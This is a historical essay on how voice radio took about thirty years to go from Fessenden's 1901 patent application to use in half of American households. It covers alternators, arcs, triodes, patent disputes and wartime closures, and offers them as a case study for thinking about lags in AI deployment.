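# How long radio took to go from invention to mass use, and what that suggests about AI deployment

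## Radio from the 1901 patent application to the broadcasts of 1920

Radio sends signals without wires, using electromagnetic waves. The German physicist Heinrich Hertz had produced and detected such waves by 1888, and by 1901 companies were selling telegrams sent by radio in Morse code. In May of that year Reginald Fessenden, a Canadian-born engineer, applied for an American patent on a type of transmitter that could carry a voice. Regular broadcasting to the American public began in November 1920, and about half of American households owned a radio by around 1931.

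Radio took thirty years to get from a patent application to the ordinary living room, and knowing what caused the delay could help people plan for artificial intelligence. AI developers regularly publish results in which a system does some task for the first time. Employers, schools and governments then have to guess whether that task will change next year or in twenty years. Radio is a single case from another century, so it can't be used to predict how long AI will take. It may still provide a list, with dates, of things that can delay the use of a working capability, which planners can check against AI.

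### How a radio wave carries a voice

A transmitter drives an electric current back and forth in an antenna, and the antenna gives off a wave that rises and falls at the same rate. That rate, in cycles per second, is the wave's frequency. The passing wave produces a much weaker copy of the current in the receiver's antenna. A detector in the receiver turns this copy into something a person can notice, such as a click or a sound in an earphone. The detector is necessary because the current reverses tens of thousands of times a second or more, too fast for an earphone to follow or an ear to hear.

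The earliest transmitters used sparks. Electricity built up on the antenna until it jumped a gap, and the discharge produced a short burst of radio waves that died away, followed by silence until the next spark. This worked for Morse code because the receiving operator only had to tell whether bursts were arriving, and for how long. Speech was harder to send because it changes thousands of times a second, and the transmitter produced no waves between bursts to carry those changes. The sparks also added their own noise in the earphone.

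Fessenden (1908), in *Wireless Telephony*, reported that a spark transmitter could carry fairly satisfactory speech at 5,000 interruptions a second under favorable conditions. But below 20,000 sparks a second, listeners heard a high-pitched note that became annoying with use, and he concluded that really good speech needed a practically continuous wave. It also needed some way to vary the wave in step with the sound, and a receiver that responded continuously and in proportion to the energy reaching it. The coherer, the common detector of the 1890s, could not do that because it was a tube of metal filings that began to conduct when a wave arrived and went on conducting until something tapped it.

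The usual way to put sound on a steady wave is amplitude modulation, or AM. In symbols, the transmitted signal is

s(t) = A[1 + m x(t)] cos(2πft)

Here t is the time in seconds and s(t) is the signal's value at that time. The carrier, cos(2πft), is a smooth wave that completes f cycles every second. Its amplitude, A, is the height of its peaks when nobody is speaking. The function x(t) is the sound, converted into an electrical signal and scaled to run between −1 and +1. The modulation index, m, normally lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly the sound changes the wave.

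Suppose the carrier runs at 50,000 cycles a second, a singer holds a pure tone of 1,000 cycles a second, and m is 0.5. The bracket then rises to 1.5 and falls to 0.5 a thousand times a second, so the peaks of the wave move between 1.5A and 0.5A. Each cycle of the tone spans fifty carrier cycles, which is enough to trace its shape. The detector removes the fast oscillation and keeps the slow rise and fall of the peaks, which is the tone. If m were above 1, the bracket would drop below zero in loud passages, and a simple detector would distort the sound. With a spark transmitter, A collapses after every spark, and the collapse gets mixed up with the voice.

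Early equipment achieved a fairly small m. *Experiments and Results in Wireless Telephony* (Grant, 1907) described a Fessenden microphone whose diaphragm formed one plate of a condenser, a device that stores charge. Pushing the diaphragm in by a hundredth of an inch cut the current from 3.1 amperes to 2.5, about a fifth. If the current rose by as much when the diaphragm moved outward, m was roughly 0.2.

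### What Fessenden patented

The 1901 patent is US patent 706,737, *Wireless telegraphy*. Fessenden filed the application on 29 May 1901 and the Patent Office issued the patent on 12 August 1902, so sources date it to either year. Much of it is about antennas. Experimenters at the time were using waves of 2 million cycles a second or more, and Fessenden proposed using 100,000 or lower. At that frequency, he argued, a rotating machine could drive the antenna directly, without a spark gap. He called the machine an alternating-current dynamo, which engineers now call an alternator.

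Low frequencies also made a plain vertical wire impractical as an antenna. Such a wire resonates best when it is a quarter of a wavelength long, and at 90,000 cycles a second the wavelength is about two miles, so the wire would have to be half a mile high. Fessenden instead gave the antenna a large capacity for storing charge, for example by building it as a wide cage of parallel wires. An antenna's natural frequency is 1/(2π√(LC)), where C is its capacity and L its inductance, a measure of how strongly it resists changes in current. Quadrupling C therefore halves the frequency without adding height. The operator ran the alternator at exactly the antenna's natural frequency, so that each push of current added to the last. Fessenden reckoned that a machine generating 1,000 volts could put 100,000 volts on the antenna in this way.

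He also showed how low frequencies could help people who still used spark gaps. With 10,000 sparks a second and an antenna that oscillates at 90,000 cycles a second, only nine cycles fit between sparks, so bursts that last ten cycles before fading join up and the radiation is practically continuous. At a million cycles a second, each burst would have to last a hundred cycles.

The weak point was the alternator, because nobody had one that ran fast enough. Fessenden wrote that a dynamo whose rim moved at half a mile a minute had given 10,000 cycles a second. He reasoned that a nickel-steel rotor could safely turn at five miles a minute and so give 100,000. In 1902 General Electric delivered a 10,000-cycle machine, but Grant reported that its frequency was too low to produce radio waves directly, so Fessenden had to keep using a spark gap with it. By Fessenden's later account, his station had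 a 50,000-cycle alternator by the summer of 1906, and machines running at 100,000 followed in 1907, six years after the application.

Some specialists doubted the principle as well as the machine. According to Fessenden, the British engineer John Ambrose Fleming believed that only an abrupt impulse could start a wave. After seeing the alternator work, Grant wrote that it did what Fleming had called impossible in his latest book.

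The 21 claims of patent 706,737, which define what its owner can stop others from doing, cover antennas, alternators and a "substantially continuous stream" of waves, but not the transmission of speech. Speech is in a companion patent, number 706,747, which grew out of an application of 28 September 1901 and was issued on the same day as 706,737. That patent, *Apparatus for Signaling by Electromagnetic Waves* (Fessenden, 1902), describes how a speaker's voice could alter the antenna's tuning or resistance, so that the wave grew stronger and weaker without stopping. Its claim 14 explicitly covers speech, so calling 706,737 "the AM patent" confuses the two patents.

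The radio historian Thomas H. White traces the idea for Fessenden's fast alternator to an 1891 lecture by Frederick Trouton, who noted that an alternator would radiate if it ran fast enough. But in *Alternator-Transmitter Development (1891-1922)*, White judges Fessenden's design the first to employ the basic principles that AM stations still use. The alternator itself did not last. In the early 1920s the Radio Corporation of America planned a Long Island station with ten giant alternators for overseas telegraphy, but it installed only two before cheaper vacuum tubes made the rest unnecessary.

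### Four stages, and when radio reached them

People date radio's arrival to 1901, 1906, or 1920, and each date is defensible because each marks a different stage. Invention means working out a device in enough detail for others to build it, and a patent application gives it a convenient date. A demonstration is the first time a capability is shown to work before witnesses or in a published test, whatever its cost or reliability. First commercial use is the first regular service or product offered to customers. Mass adoption is use by half of the relevant population, which for radio in the United States means half of all households. A lag is the time between any two of these milestones, and it means little unless both are named.

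Any estimate of how long radio took also has to specify the capability, because radio telegraphy was already a business when voice radio was still a proposal. White's *Pioneering U.S. Radio Activities (1897-1917)* cites a Honolulu newspaper advertisement for wireless telegrams between the Hawaiian islands, dated 22 May 1901, a week before Fessenden filed his application. That service soon broke down. A link between Catalina Island and the California mainland, which opened in August 1902, seems to have been the first permanent commercial radio service that an American firm set up in the country. Both services carried only Morse code.

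The first commercial use of broadcasting is usually dated to 2 November 1920, when the Pittsburgh station KDKA, owned by the manufacturer Westinghouse, read out the returns of the presidential election. *Celebrating 100 Years of Commercial Radio*, a timeline from the American communications regulator, the FCC, lists this as the first scheduled broadcast. Fessenden had tried years earlier to sell radiotelephones for private conversation, without success, so a stricter reader could date the first commercial offer of voice radio to before 1920. However, households eventually bought radios to hear broadcasts.

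Mass adoption came around 1931. The country had roughly 30 million households, and the Census Bureau's *Radio and Television Stations, Sets Produced, and Households With Sets* reports that 13.75 million of them had a radio in mid-1930 and 16.7 million a year later. The dates of the station counts below come from an earlier edition of the same series, *Radio and Television Stations, Sets Produced, and Families With Sets*.

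| Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1900 | Fessenden sends speech one mile in Maryland, using 10,000 sparks a second | Demonstration (speech by spark) |
| 29 May 1901 | Fessenden applies for patent 706,737 | Invention |
| 12 August 1902 | The Patent Office issues patents 706,737 and 706,747 | Invention |
| August 1902 | The Catalina Island link opens | First commercial use (Morse code, lasting US service) |
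| 21 December 1906 | Fessenden sends speech about ten miles from Brant Rock, Massachusetts, with an alternator | Demonstration (speech by continuous wave) |
| About 1915 | Improved triodes, vacuum tubes that can amplify and generate radio signals, begin to transform transmitters | Missing component arrives |
| 1917 to 1919 | The US government keeps private stations off the air because of the First World War | Barrier to use |
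| 2 November 1920 | KDKA broadcasts election returns | First commercial use (broadcasting) |
| January 1922 to March 1923 | Stations on the air rise from 30 to 556 | Spread after first commercial use |
| April 1930 | The census finds radios in 12 million households, about 40% | Spread after first commercial use |
| About 1931 | More than half of households have a radio | Mass adoption |

Two rows count as demonstrations because Fessenden showed two different things. In the Maryland test words got through, but Grant described a disagreeable noise that was at times overpowering, and the method had no commercial success. At Brant Rock, invited guests heard speech sent by the method that broadcasting later used. The lag to KDKA's broadcast is nineteen years and five months from the patent application, but just under fourteen years from Brant Rock. Both starting dates are accurate, so a writer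 can make radio look slow or quick by choosing between them. Claims about AI leave the same room for choice, since a test result, a product launch and daily use by half the public can be years apart.

Radio was delayed partly because voice transmission lacked several complements, which is what economists call the other things an invention needs before it is useful. By 1906 an alternator could produce a steady wave, but no one could yet amplify the voice signal before it reached the antenna or the faint signal at the receiver. Engineers eventually used the triode to amplify both.

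Patents and the First World War delayed radio further. Rival companies held patents on parts needed in the same radio set, and the war closed private stations just as vacuum tubes were becoming good.

The lack of a paying use also delayed radio. Grant, reviewing the Brant Rock test in a telephone-industry journal, already noted that the system would suit sending news and music to many subscribers at once. But Fessenden and his backers hoped to sell it to the telephone company AT&T, and it was unclear who would pay for a program that anyone with a receiver could pick up for free. This problem and the shortage of components overlapped for years, so one cannot divide the three decades neatly among the causes.

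Households took most of the 1920s to acquire radios. Stations multiplied in 1922, but a family had to buy or build a receiver to hear them, and only about 60,000 American households had one that year.

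## How engineers learned to transmit and amplify a voice, 1900 to 1915

Fessenden first sent speech by radio a few months before he filed his 1901 patent application, but engineers did not deliberately send speech across the Atlantic until 1915. Alternators and arcs were producing steady waves by 1909. Amplification took longer, although the American inventor Lee de Forest had been selling the triode as an unreliable detector since about 1907.

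### Speech by spark

In 1900 Fessenden was working for the US Weather Bureau, which wanted a chain of coastal telegraph stations to exchange weather data, and he pursued speech transmission alongside that job. He and his assistants put up two 50-foot masts a mile apart in Maryland and produced the sparks with an induction coil, which gives a pulse of high voltage each time its supply current breaks. The usual devices for breaking the current were slow. *The Continuous Wave* (Aitken, 1985), a history of early American radio technology, cites an estimate of eight sparks a second for Marconi's equipment. Fessenden broke the current with a finely grooved phonograph cylinder, which could in theory do so 10,000 times a second.

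He then put a carbon microphone, which holds loose carbon grains behind a diaphragm, in the antenna circuit. Sound squeezes the grains and lowers their resistance, so the current rises and falls with the voice. Halper (2019) writes in *What Do We Really Know About Reginald Fessenden?* that an assistant at the far mast heard the words and acknowledged them in Morse code. Grant placed the test in the autumn, but Invention & Technology's *Voice Over Radio* (2010) dates it to 23 December 1900.

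Loud noise accompanied the words, because the earphone reproduced every irregularity in the sparks. Fessenden also came to believe that his cylinder was producing fewer than 10,000 sparks a second, when speech needed at least 20,000.

Fessenden got a steadier spark by enclosing the gap in compressed nitrogen. He then replaced the cylinder with the 10,000-cycle alternator from General Electric. The alternator's voltage peaked twice per cycle, once in each direction, so it could fire the gap 20,000 times a second. Grant dates its delivery to 1902, but Aitken says it did not reach Fessenden until March 1903.

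By then Fessenden had left the Weather Bureau after a quarrel over his patents. Two Pittsburgh businessmen, T. H. Given and Hay Walker, were paying for his research through a new firm, the National Electric Signaling Company. In 1904 the company advertised radiotelephones that combined the alternator and spark gap, with a guaranteed range of 25 miles. A customer could order a voice radio sixteen years before KDKA's election broadcast. Fessenden still wanted to get rid of the spark gap.

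### An alternator fast enough for radio

An alternator's frequency is the number of cycles it generates per turn multiplied by the number of turns per second. Charles Steinmetz, General Electric's leading expert on alternating current, had wound the coils of the 10,000-cycle machine on the rotating part, and they would have started to fly apart above about 3,760 turns a minute.

Ernst Alexanderson, a 26-year-old Swedish engineer who had recently joined the company, designed the next machine. He kept all the wire still and spun two steel disks with teeth around their rims on either side of a ring of coils. Each passing tooth generated one cycle. A twelve-inch disk with teeth an eighth of an inch apart has room for about 300 of them. At 10,000 turns a minute, or 167 a second, it generates about 50,000 cycles a second. To reach 100,000, it must make 20,000 turns a minute, which moves its rim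 at almost twelve miles a minute, compared with the five miles a minute proposed in Fessenden's patent.

Alexanderson tested the machine in a pit surrounded by sandbags, in case it broke up. The belt that drove it slipped, so he could not get past 50,000 cycles. In August 1906 the machine reached Fessenden's station at Brant Rock, where new belting raised the limit to 76,000.

It was also weak. Grant gave its output as about a quarter of a kilowatt at 60,000 cycles, the frequency at which Fessenden usually ran it. At 76,000 cycles, according to Aitken, it produced less than 50 watts. Fessenden was partly responsible, because he had insisted on mounting the coils on wood. He expected iron to waste energy at high frequencies, and Alexanderson, who preferred iron, gave way to the customer. Howeth (1963), in *The Early Radio Industry and the United States Navy*, attributes the lack of power entirely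 to this choice. Aitken says the machine had another fault, because the rims of its disks deformed slightly at speed. A later machine with a single disk and an iron core delivered 2 kilowatts at 100,000 cycles, and Fessenden could use it from 1909.

### The Brant Rock demonstration and AT&T's decision

Fessenden invited reporters, engineers and potential buyers to Brant Rock on 21 December 1906. The guests included Arthur Kennelly of Harvard, Elihu Thomson of General Electric and Greenleaf Pickard of AT&T's Boston laboratory. The alternator fed the antenna through a transformer, with a carbon microphone between the alternator and the ground.

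At Plymouth, about ten miles away, the receiver used Fessenden's liquid barretter as its detector. He discovered it by accident when acid ate through a fine platinum wire he was cleaning, and the broken wire responded to radio waves better than whole ones did. In the finished device, current from the antenna heated a tiny volume of acid and changed its resistance. This varied the battery current through the earphone, producing sound. Unlike the coherer, the barretter followed the strength of the wave continuously.

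Some of the guests spoke to Plymouth, and the staff played phonograph records. Grant found nearly all of the speech and music distinctly intelligible. One expert, judging by ear, thought the transmission rather better than through 25 miles of standard telephone cable. Fessenden also connected ordinary telephone lines to the radio link, so that a call could pass from wire to radio and back to wire. The user still had to throw a switch to change from talking to listening. The season was also favorable, because in summer any passing thunderstorm would have caused a great deal of static at such a low frequency, according to a modern editor's note to Grant's article.

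Fessenden later described a voice transmission over a much greater distance that same autumn. An operator at his company's station in Machrihanish, Scotland, had written that he heard a Brant Rock engineer giving instructions about a dynamo. The date and time matched the engineer's log of a voice test with Plymouth. Aitken considers this evidence at least as good as the evidence for Marconi's first transatlantic signal in 1901, but notes that only unusual atmospheric conditions could explain the reception. A gale brought down the Scottish antenna in December, before Fessenden could try again.

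Pickard gave AT&T a favorable report, calling the speech "distinctly commercial", although its loudness varied. He thought the same apparatus could work over a hundred miles, and he expected several hundred with further development. A second engineer, E. H. Colpitts, was also positive, and in April 1907 AT&T's chief engineer, Hammond Hayes, advised the company's president to seek an agreement with Fessenden. AT&T had good reason to look at alternatives to wire, because its lines could carry intelligible speech only about 1,700 miles, enough to link New York with Omaha but not with California.

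AT&T never made an offer. The company was short of money in 1907, and control passed from Boston bankers to a New York group, which replaced the president and Hayes. The new management cut research and closed the Boston department that had taken an interest in radio. In July the company's patent counsel told the new president, Theodore Vail, that radio would not replace telephone wires in practice before Fessenden's fundamental patents expired. If that was right, AT&T could wait until then and use the technology for free.

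The editor's note to Grant's article gives the simpler explanation that AT&T correctly judged the system too unrefined for commercial service. But the engineers who examined the system recommended pursuing it. Still, ten miles was far short of the distances that interested AT&T, and Fessenden had no good way to increase his transmitting power. The new managers may have made a sound technical decision for mostly financial reasons.

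Popular histories often skip the demonstration and describe a broadcast three days later instead. In the usual version, Fessenden played "O Holy Night" on the violin to ships' radio operators on Christmas Eve, sang, and read from the Bible. Invention & Technology presents this as fact, and in 1985 Aitken considered the broadcast's success beyond dispute. But Halper, a media historian, searched newspapers and magazines published between 1906 and 1928 and found no mention of it. Fessenden also left it out of a list of his achievements he published in 1925. The earliest printed accounts Halper found include a 1930 newspaper column and a 1940 biography of Fessenden by his widow.

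Fessenden certainly could have made the broadcast. The lack of reports does not prove that he didn't, and Halper does not claim that it never happened. But 21 December is a much safer date for a demonstration, because Grant was there and published his account within weeks.

### The microphone in the antenna circuit

A speaking voice carries about a hundred-thousandth of a watt. At Brant Rock, Fessenden had to use that voice to control the transmitter's whole output without an electronic amplifier. He passed the entire antenna current through the microphone's carbon grains, so the current the carbon could carry limited how powerful a wave he could control.

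The power that an antenna radiates is

P = I²R

where P is in watts, I is the antenna current in amperes, and R is the radiation resistance in ohms, a measure of how effectively the antenna turns current into waves. Halving the current cuts the power to a quarter.

Pickard reported that the Brant Rock antenna radiated only 12 watts with the alternator in use. Grant reported a current of about 3 amperes in one test on the Plymouth circuit. If both figures describe the same operating conditions, R was 12/3², or about 1.3 ohms. The table applies this estimate to the current limits Grant reported.

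| Microphone | Most current it could control | Radiated power if R is 1.3 ohms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary carbon microphone | 0.5 amperes | 0.3 watts |
| Special heavy-duty microphone | 2.5 amperes | 8 watts |
| Several carbon units together | 10 amperes | 130 watts |

A different antenna would change the wattages but not their ratios. The best arrangement carried 20 times the current of an ordinary microphone and so allowed 400 times the power. The range increased at most 20-fold, because even over ideal ground the strength of the wave is proportional to the antenna current divided by the distance.

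Heat limited how much current the microphones could carry. Grant reported that a carbon microphone worked best when its resistance equaled the antenna's radiation resistance. At that resistance, the microphone turns as much power into heat as the antenna radiates. For the last row of the table, that is 130 watts of heat in a set of microphones.

The result was fairly shallow modulation. Suppose a voice makes the microphone's resistance swing between 0.5R and 1.5R, where R is its resting value. If the voltage is constant and the rest of the circuit has a fixed resistance of R, the total resistance is 2R at rest and varies between 1.5R and 2.5R. The current then rises by a third and falls by a fifth. The unequal swings also distort the voice slightly.

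Fessenden cut deep grooves into the metal case of his microphone to help it cool, and the version he was using in 1906 could carry 3 amperes without damage. By contrast, a writer in the magazine Radio Broadcast recalled a German-built radiotelephone that used up a microphone costing almost $2 for every five minutes of conversation. In months of trials over 18 miles, voice or phonograph music got through only about half a dozen times, for a few moments each time.

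For currents above 10 amperes, Fessenden proposed a relay. The weak current from an ordinary telephone would pass through electromagnets, whose changing pull would make a small armature press on a larger chamber of carbon. Several relays in series could work from one microphone. This mechanical amplifier let a distant caller on a telephone line operate the transmitter, but the antenna current still had to pass through carbon, which caused the same heat problem. Engineers kept working on such arrangements for years. The textbook *Radiotelephony* (Goldsmith, 1918) covers multiple and high-current microphones from several inventors.

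### Arc transmitters

The electric arc was another source of steady waves, and eventually a much more powerful one. An arc is a continuous discharge between two electrodes, familiar at the time from street lamps. The voltage across an arc falls as the current rises, the opposite of what happens in a wire, and engineers call this negative resistance.

In 1900 the English engineer William Duddell connected a condenser across an arc lamp and found, to his surprise, that the arc gave out a musical note. The condenser and the inductance of its wiring were passing energy back and forth at their natural frequency. Resistance would normally have used up that energy within a few cycles, but the arc replaced it from the lamp's direct current.

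If the coil and condenser have a resistance of 1.5 ohms, and the voltage across the arc falls by 2 volts for each extra ampere, the arc's resistance is −2 ohms and the total is −0.5 ohms. A small oscillation then grows with every cycle until the swings are so wide that the arc's average negative resistance just cancels the losses. After that, the circuit produces a wave of constant strength for as long as the direct current lasts.

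Elihu Thomson had patented a similar circuit in 1893, apparently without Duddell's knowledge. Duddell never got above about 10,000 cycles a second, and he believed the effect would disappear near 100,000. The Danish engineer Valdemar Poulsen reached higher frequencies by burning the arc in hydrogen or a hydrocarbon vapor, such as alcohol, and placing it in a magnetic field. With these changes, which he patented in 1903, he easily reached 150,000 cycles.

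Arcs worked less well for speech. Fessenden tried Thomson's version in 1901 and 1902 and found that both its frequency and its strength wandered. He steadied the frequency, but Grant reported that no arrangement Fessenden tried removed the scratching and hissing from the receiver.

The US Navy bought 26 of de Forest's arc radiotelephones for the fleet it sent around the world in 1907. Installers had little time to fit them, and the crews had little training. The fleet commander ordered all but one dismantled as soon as the ships left port, according to Aitken. Howeth, a naval officer, also blames the failure on the Navy's improper use of the sets, so the episode is weak evidence against the equipment.

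Arcs did far better with Morse code. In 1913, at its station in Arlington, Virginia, the Navy compared a 100-kilowatt spark transmitter designed by Fessenden with a 30-kilowatt arc transmitter from the Federal Telegraph Company of California. A ship sailing to Gibraltar received the arc at least as well as the spark. In Panama, operators could read messages from the arc when they could not hear the spark at all.

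The arc's designer, Cyril Elwell, had told the Navy that his machine would put about 50 amperes into the antenna. That was five times the maximum current that Fessenden's grouped microphones could control, and 25 times the power in the same antenna. A telegraph operator could use all of it, because a key only has to switch the wave between two states. By 1913, telegraphy had enough power, but microphones still could not control most of that power to transmit a voice.

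### The triode as a detector

Receivers were also not very sensitive. Grant reported that the liquid barretter used only about a tenth of 1% of the energy in a weak signal. It needed at least a thousandth of an erg, a very small unit of energy, to register a signal, whereas an ordinary earphone could respond to less than a millionth of an erg. Strengthening the signal at the receiver would have increased the range without a bigger transmitter.

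The device that eventually did so developed from the electric light bulb. In the early 1880s Thomas Edison found that current could cross the space inside a bulb from the hot filament to a separate piece of metal, as long as the metal was positively charged. John Ambrose Fleming, an adviser to the Marconi company who doubted Fessenden's alternator, found a use for this in 1904. Because current could cross the bulb in only one direction, the bulb turned the alternating current from an antenna into one-way pulses that a meter could register.

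De Forest had copies of Fleming's valve made late in 1905, as Tyne established in *Saga of the Vacuum Tube* (1977) from the records of de Forest's tube manufacturer. In October 1906, de Forest presented a very similar tube of his own, the audion, without mentioning Fleming.

The following month, on 25 November 1906, he ordered tubes with a third electrode, a zigzag of wire called the grid, between the filament and the metal plate. A small voltage on the grid can greatly increase or reduce the current that reaches the plate. Suppose one extra volt on the grid raises the plate current by 0.0005 amperes, and this current flows through a resistance of 20,000 ohms. The voltage across the resistance then changes by 0.0005 × 20,000, or 10 volts. A battery supplies the power, and the incoming signal only has to control it.

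De Forest sold the tube as a detector, and few people were impressed. It cost $5, about half a skilled laborer's weekly wage. Each tube behaved differently, its behavior changed with age, and it was useless once the filament burned out. Navy operators made the filaments burn out sooner by turning them up to get more sensitivity. The new crystal detectors were cheaper, more reliable, and needed no batteries.

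### Amplification and feedback

The same triode can detect or amplify, depending on how the user sets it up. A graph of its plate current against grid voltage has a bend and a fairly straight stretch. At the bend, a rise in grid voltage changes the current more than an equal fall does, so the average current follows the strength of the radio wave and the tube works as a detector. On the straight stretch, equal rises and falls change the current equally, so the tube produces a larger copy of the signal with little distortion.

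Fritz Lowenstein, an engineer who had worked with de Forest, found a practical way to keep the tube on the straight stretch. In May 1911 he became a consultant to John Hays Hammond Jr., a wealthy young inventor who wanted to steer boats and torpedoes by radio and so needed weak signals to operate motors. Lowenstein removed a condenser from the grid circuit and put in a small battery that held the grid at a negative voltage. On 13 November 1911 he reported a successful test over a long telephone line and wrote to Hammond that his voice had come through "with every shade of its personal characteristics".

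Lowenstein showed the amplifier to AT&T in January 1912. He had no patent on the circuit yet, so he brought it in a padlocked box lined with lead to keep out X-rays. AT&T did not buy the amplifier, even after he opened the box in June.

De Forest reached the same result by trial and error. He was working for Federal Telegraph, which needed an amplifier to make slowed-down recordings of fast Morse code audible. In the summer of 1912, he and two colleagues, Charles Logwood and Herbert van Etten, tried audions in one circuit after another, using a ticking watch as a test sound. By August they had an amplifier, and they could feed the output of one tube into the next to amplify the signal further.

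At the end of October he took the equipment to AT&T in New York. It amplified faint sounds well, but at the power of a normal telephone line it distorted speech and the tubes filled with a blue haze. This time AT&T thought the device was worth developing, and in 1913 it paid $50,000 for the right to use the triode outside radio.

The amplifier also tended to howl. This happens when part of the output finds its way back to the input. If A is the amplifier's gain and β is the fraction of the output that returns in step with the original signal, the overall gain is

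G = A/(1 − Aβ)

Without feedback, an amplifier with a gain of 10 makes a signal 10 times larger. Returning 5% of the output to the input raises the gain to 20, and returning 9% raises it to 100. At 10%, the returned signal is enough to sustain the output by itself, so the circuit oscillates without an input. In practice, the oscillation grows until the tube reaches its maximum output, and a coil and condenser set its frequency.

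Edwin Armstrong, then a student at Columbia University, understood that feedback made a tube a far more sensitive receiver just below the point of oscillation and a generator of continuous waves beyond it. His father would not pay for a patent application, so Armstrong had a drawing of the circuit notarized on 31 January 1913.

De Forest's group had recorded an oscillating audion on 6 August 1912, but Aitken finds ample testimony that de Forest then saw the oscillation as a fault to eliminate. Lowenstein and the German engineer Alexander Meissner also made triodes oscillate at about this time, and litigation over who came first lasted two decades.

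An oscillating triode also made an older invention of Fessenden's practical. In 1901 he had worked out what he called the heterodyne principle: mixing an incoming wave with a second wave of slightly different frequency produces a tone at the difference between their frequencies. For example, a signal at 1,600,000 cycles a second and a local wave, generated at the receiver, at 1,601,000 give an audible tone of 1,000. This was especially useful for Morse code sent by continuous waves, which an ordinary detector turned into clicks. For a decade the only reasonable source of the local wave was a small arc, which was noisy and hard to keep on frequency, whereas a triode could generate the wave quietly.

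### High vacuum and the tests of 1915

The blue haze in de Forest's audion tubes came from gas that he left in deliberately. He believed that charged gas particles carried the current, which was true of his tubes. A trace of gas also made the audion a better detector. But when the plate voltage went too high, large numbers of gas atoms lost electrons at once and the grid no longer controlled the current, so no one could get much power from the tube.

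Two corporate laboratories removed the gas from the tube at almost the same time. Alexanderson, who wanted a better receiver for his alternators, got one of Lowenstein's tubes from Hammond early in 1913 and sent it to General Electric's research laboratory. Irving Langmuir, who was studying light bulbs and X-ray tubes there, suspected that electrons from the hot filament could carry the current without gas. By April the laboratory had a high-vacuum triode that amplified high frequencies without distortion.

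Harold Arnold, a young physicist at AT&T, had reached the same conclusion after seeing de Forest's demonstration. He wanted a larger plate and grid, a much better vacuum, and an oxide coating on the filament that would release more electrons without more heating. AT&T needed a better amplifier for its telephone lines, and triodes helped it open coast-to-coast service around the end of 1914.

In the second half of 1915, AT&T's engineers borrowed the Navy's antenna at Arlington and sent speech and music to San Francisco, Honolulu, the Panama Canal Zone and Paris. Honolulu is 4,500 nautical miles from Arlington, about 500 times the distance that Fessenden had covered at Brant Rock. The engineers first put the voice on a weak wave and then amplified the combined signal in stages, ending with a bank of about 500 triodes. The microphone therefore had to control only a fraction of a watt instead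 of carrying the antenna current, and the triodes supplied the rest of the power.

The triode could now do each of the jobs that had held up voice radio. With feedback, it produced a steady wave without a disk spinning at twelve miles a minute or an arc burning in alcohol vapor. Other triodes added the voice to that wave and amplified it. In the receiver, triodes could detect the signal and amplify it before and after detection.

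Aitken describes the 1915 transmissions as partly a public relations stunt, and they were far from a commercial service. Using five hundred tubes in one transmitter was an expensive way to produce power, and later designers found better methods. According to the editor's note to Grant's article, the first American telephone link by radio did not open until 1920, at Catalina Island, and it used vacuum tubes at both ends.

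### Why the amplifier took so long to find

Lowenstein's successful test came almost five years after de Forest ordered the first triodes. De Forest's amplifier took five years and eight months, and General Electric's high-vacuum version took nearly six and a half years. De Forest already had the idea of amplifying in October 1906, a month before he added the grid, when he applied for a patent on a "device for amplifying feeble electrical currents", although Aitken doubts that the circuit in it would have amplified anything.

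Lack of money was part of the trouble. De Forest spent these years going from one failing company to another, and Aitken finds no important work on the audion between 1906 and 1909. As a detector, the tube also competed with crystals, which were good enough, so its customers had little reason to ask for improvements. They had even less reason to ask for a better vacuum, because the manufacturer warned them that it made the tube less sensitive. The warning was true for detection but misleading for other uses.

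AT&T had the most to gain from an amplifier and missed several chances to get one. In November 1906 an engineer who had heard de Forest speak about the two-electrode audion suggested testing it on telephone lines, with a magnetic field to control the current. The company's cuts in 1907 ended another proposal to investigate the tube. Arnold, who thought of the audion as radio equipment, later testified that he had known about the quarrel between Fleming and de Forest but had never considered what the grid could do for telephones.

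Once someone with money wanted an amplifier, the work went quickly. Lowenstein succeeded within six months of joining Hammond, although he had made some progress earlier. De Forest's group experimented for three or four weeks in the summer of 1912 before it was sure of its circuit, and General Electric had a high-vacuum tube working within months of receiving a sample. This suggests the delay was mostly because no one had made a sustained search. But an earlier search would have had poorer tools. Arnold relied on a newly invented vacuum pump and recent electron physics, so a well-funded team in 1907 might have built a triode that amplified a ticking watch but still failed on a telephone line.

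## Patents, war and the question of who would pay, 1912 to 1922

By the end of 1915 engineers could build every part of a voice radio with triodes, but KDKA's election broadcast was still five years away. The US government kept private stations off the air for half of that time. It closed them in April 1917 and did not let amateurs transmit again until October 1919. Someone could have started a regular station in the year and a half or so before the closure, or in the year after it ended. A few people did, but hardly anyone followed them.

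Tubes were still unreliable, and so many burned out during the Arlington tests that AT&T's staff made frequent trips from New York with suitcases full of replacements (Maclaurin, *Invention and Innovation in the Radio Industry*, 1949). But Arlington was trying to reach Paris, and a station for one city needed far less power. *The Anti-Commons Revisited* (Barnett, 2016) cites a New York Times report from December 1916 of people dancing to wireless music 40 miles away.

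### Who owned the parts of a radio

A patent lets its owner stop other people from using an invention, but the owner may still be unable to use it without something that another person has patented. Radio Broadcast gave an early example, in which Marconi owned the only practical telegraph system and Fleming owned the best detector for it, so Marconi had to deal with Fleming to use both. Marconi's company later acquired Fleming's patent, but by the end of the war at least five owners held the patents on the parts of a modern radio.

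| Invention | Who held the rights at the end of 1918 | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Fleming's two-electrode tube | American Marconi | Passed to RCA in 1919 |
| De Forest's triode | AT&T, with some rights left to de Forest | AT&T shared its rights with General Electric and RCA in July 1920 |
| Feedback circuit | Armstrong, with rival claims owned by AT&T, General Electric and the US government | Westinghouse bought Armstrong's patent in October 1920 and joined the RCA group in June 1921 |
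| High-vacuum triode | General Electric and AT&T, in dispute | The two companies shared their rights from July 1920 |
| Alexanderson's alternator | General Electric | RCA gained access in 1919 |
| Fessenden's continuous-wave and heterodyne patents | Fessenden's former company | Westinghouse gained control in 1920 and brought them into the group in 1921 |

AT&T paid de Forest $90,000 in 1914 for radio rights to the triode and $250,000 in 1917 for further rights, including his claim to the feedback circuit. According to Barnett, de Forest kept the right to sell radio equipment to amateurs and the government, and to make apparatus for sending and receiving news and music. AT&T left him with much of what became the broadcasting business, presumably because the business looked unimportant then.

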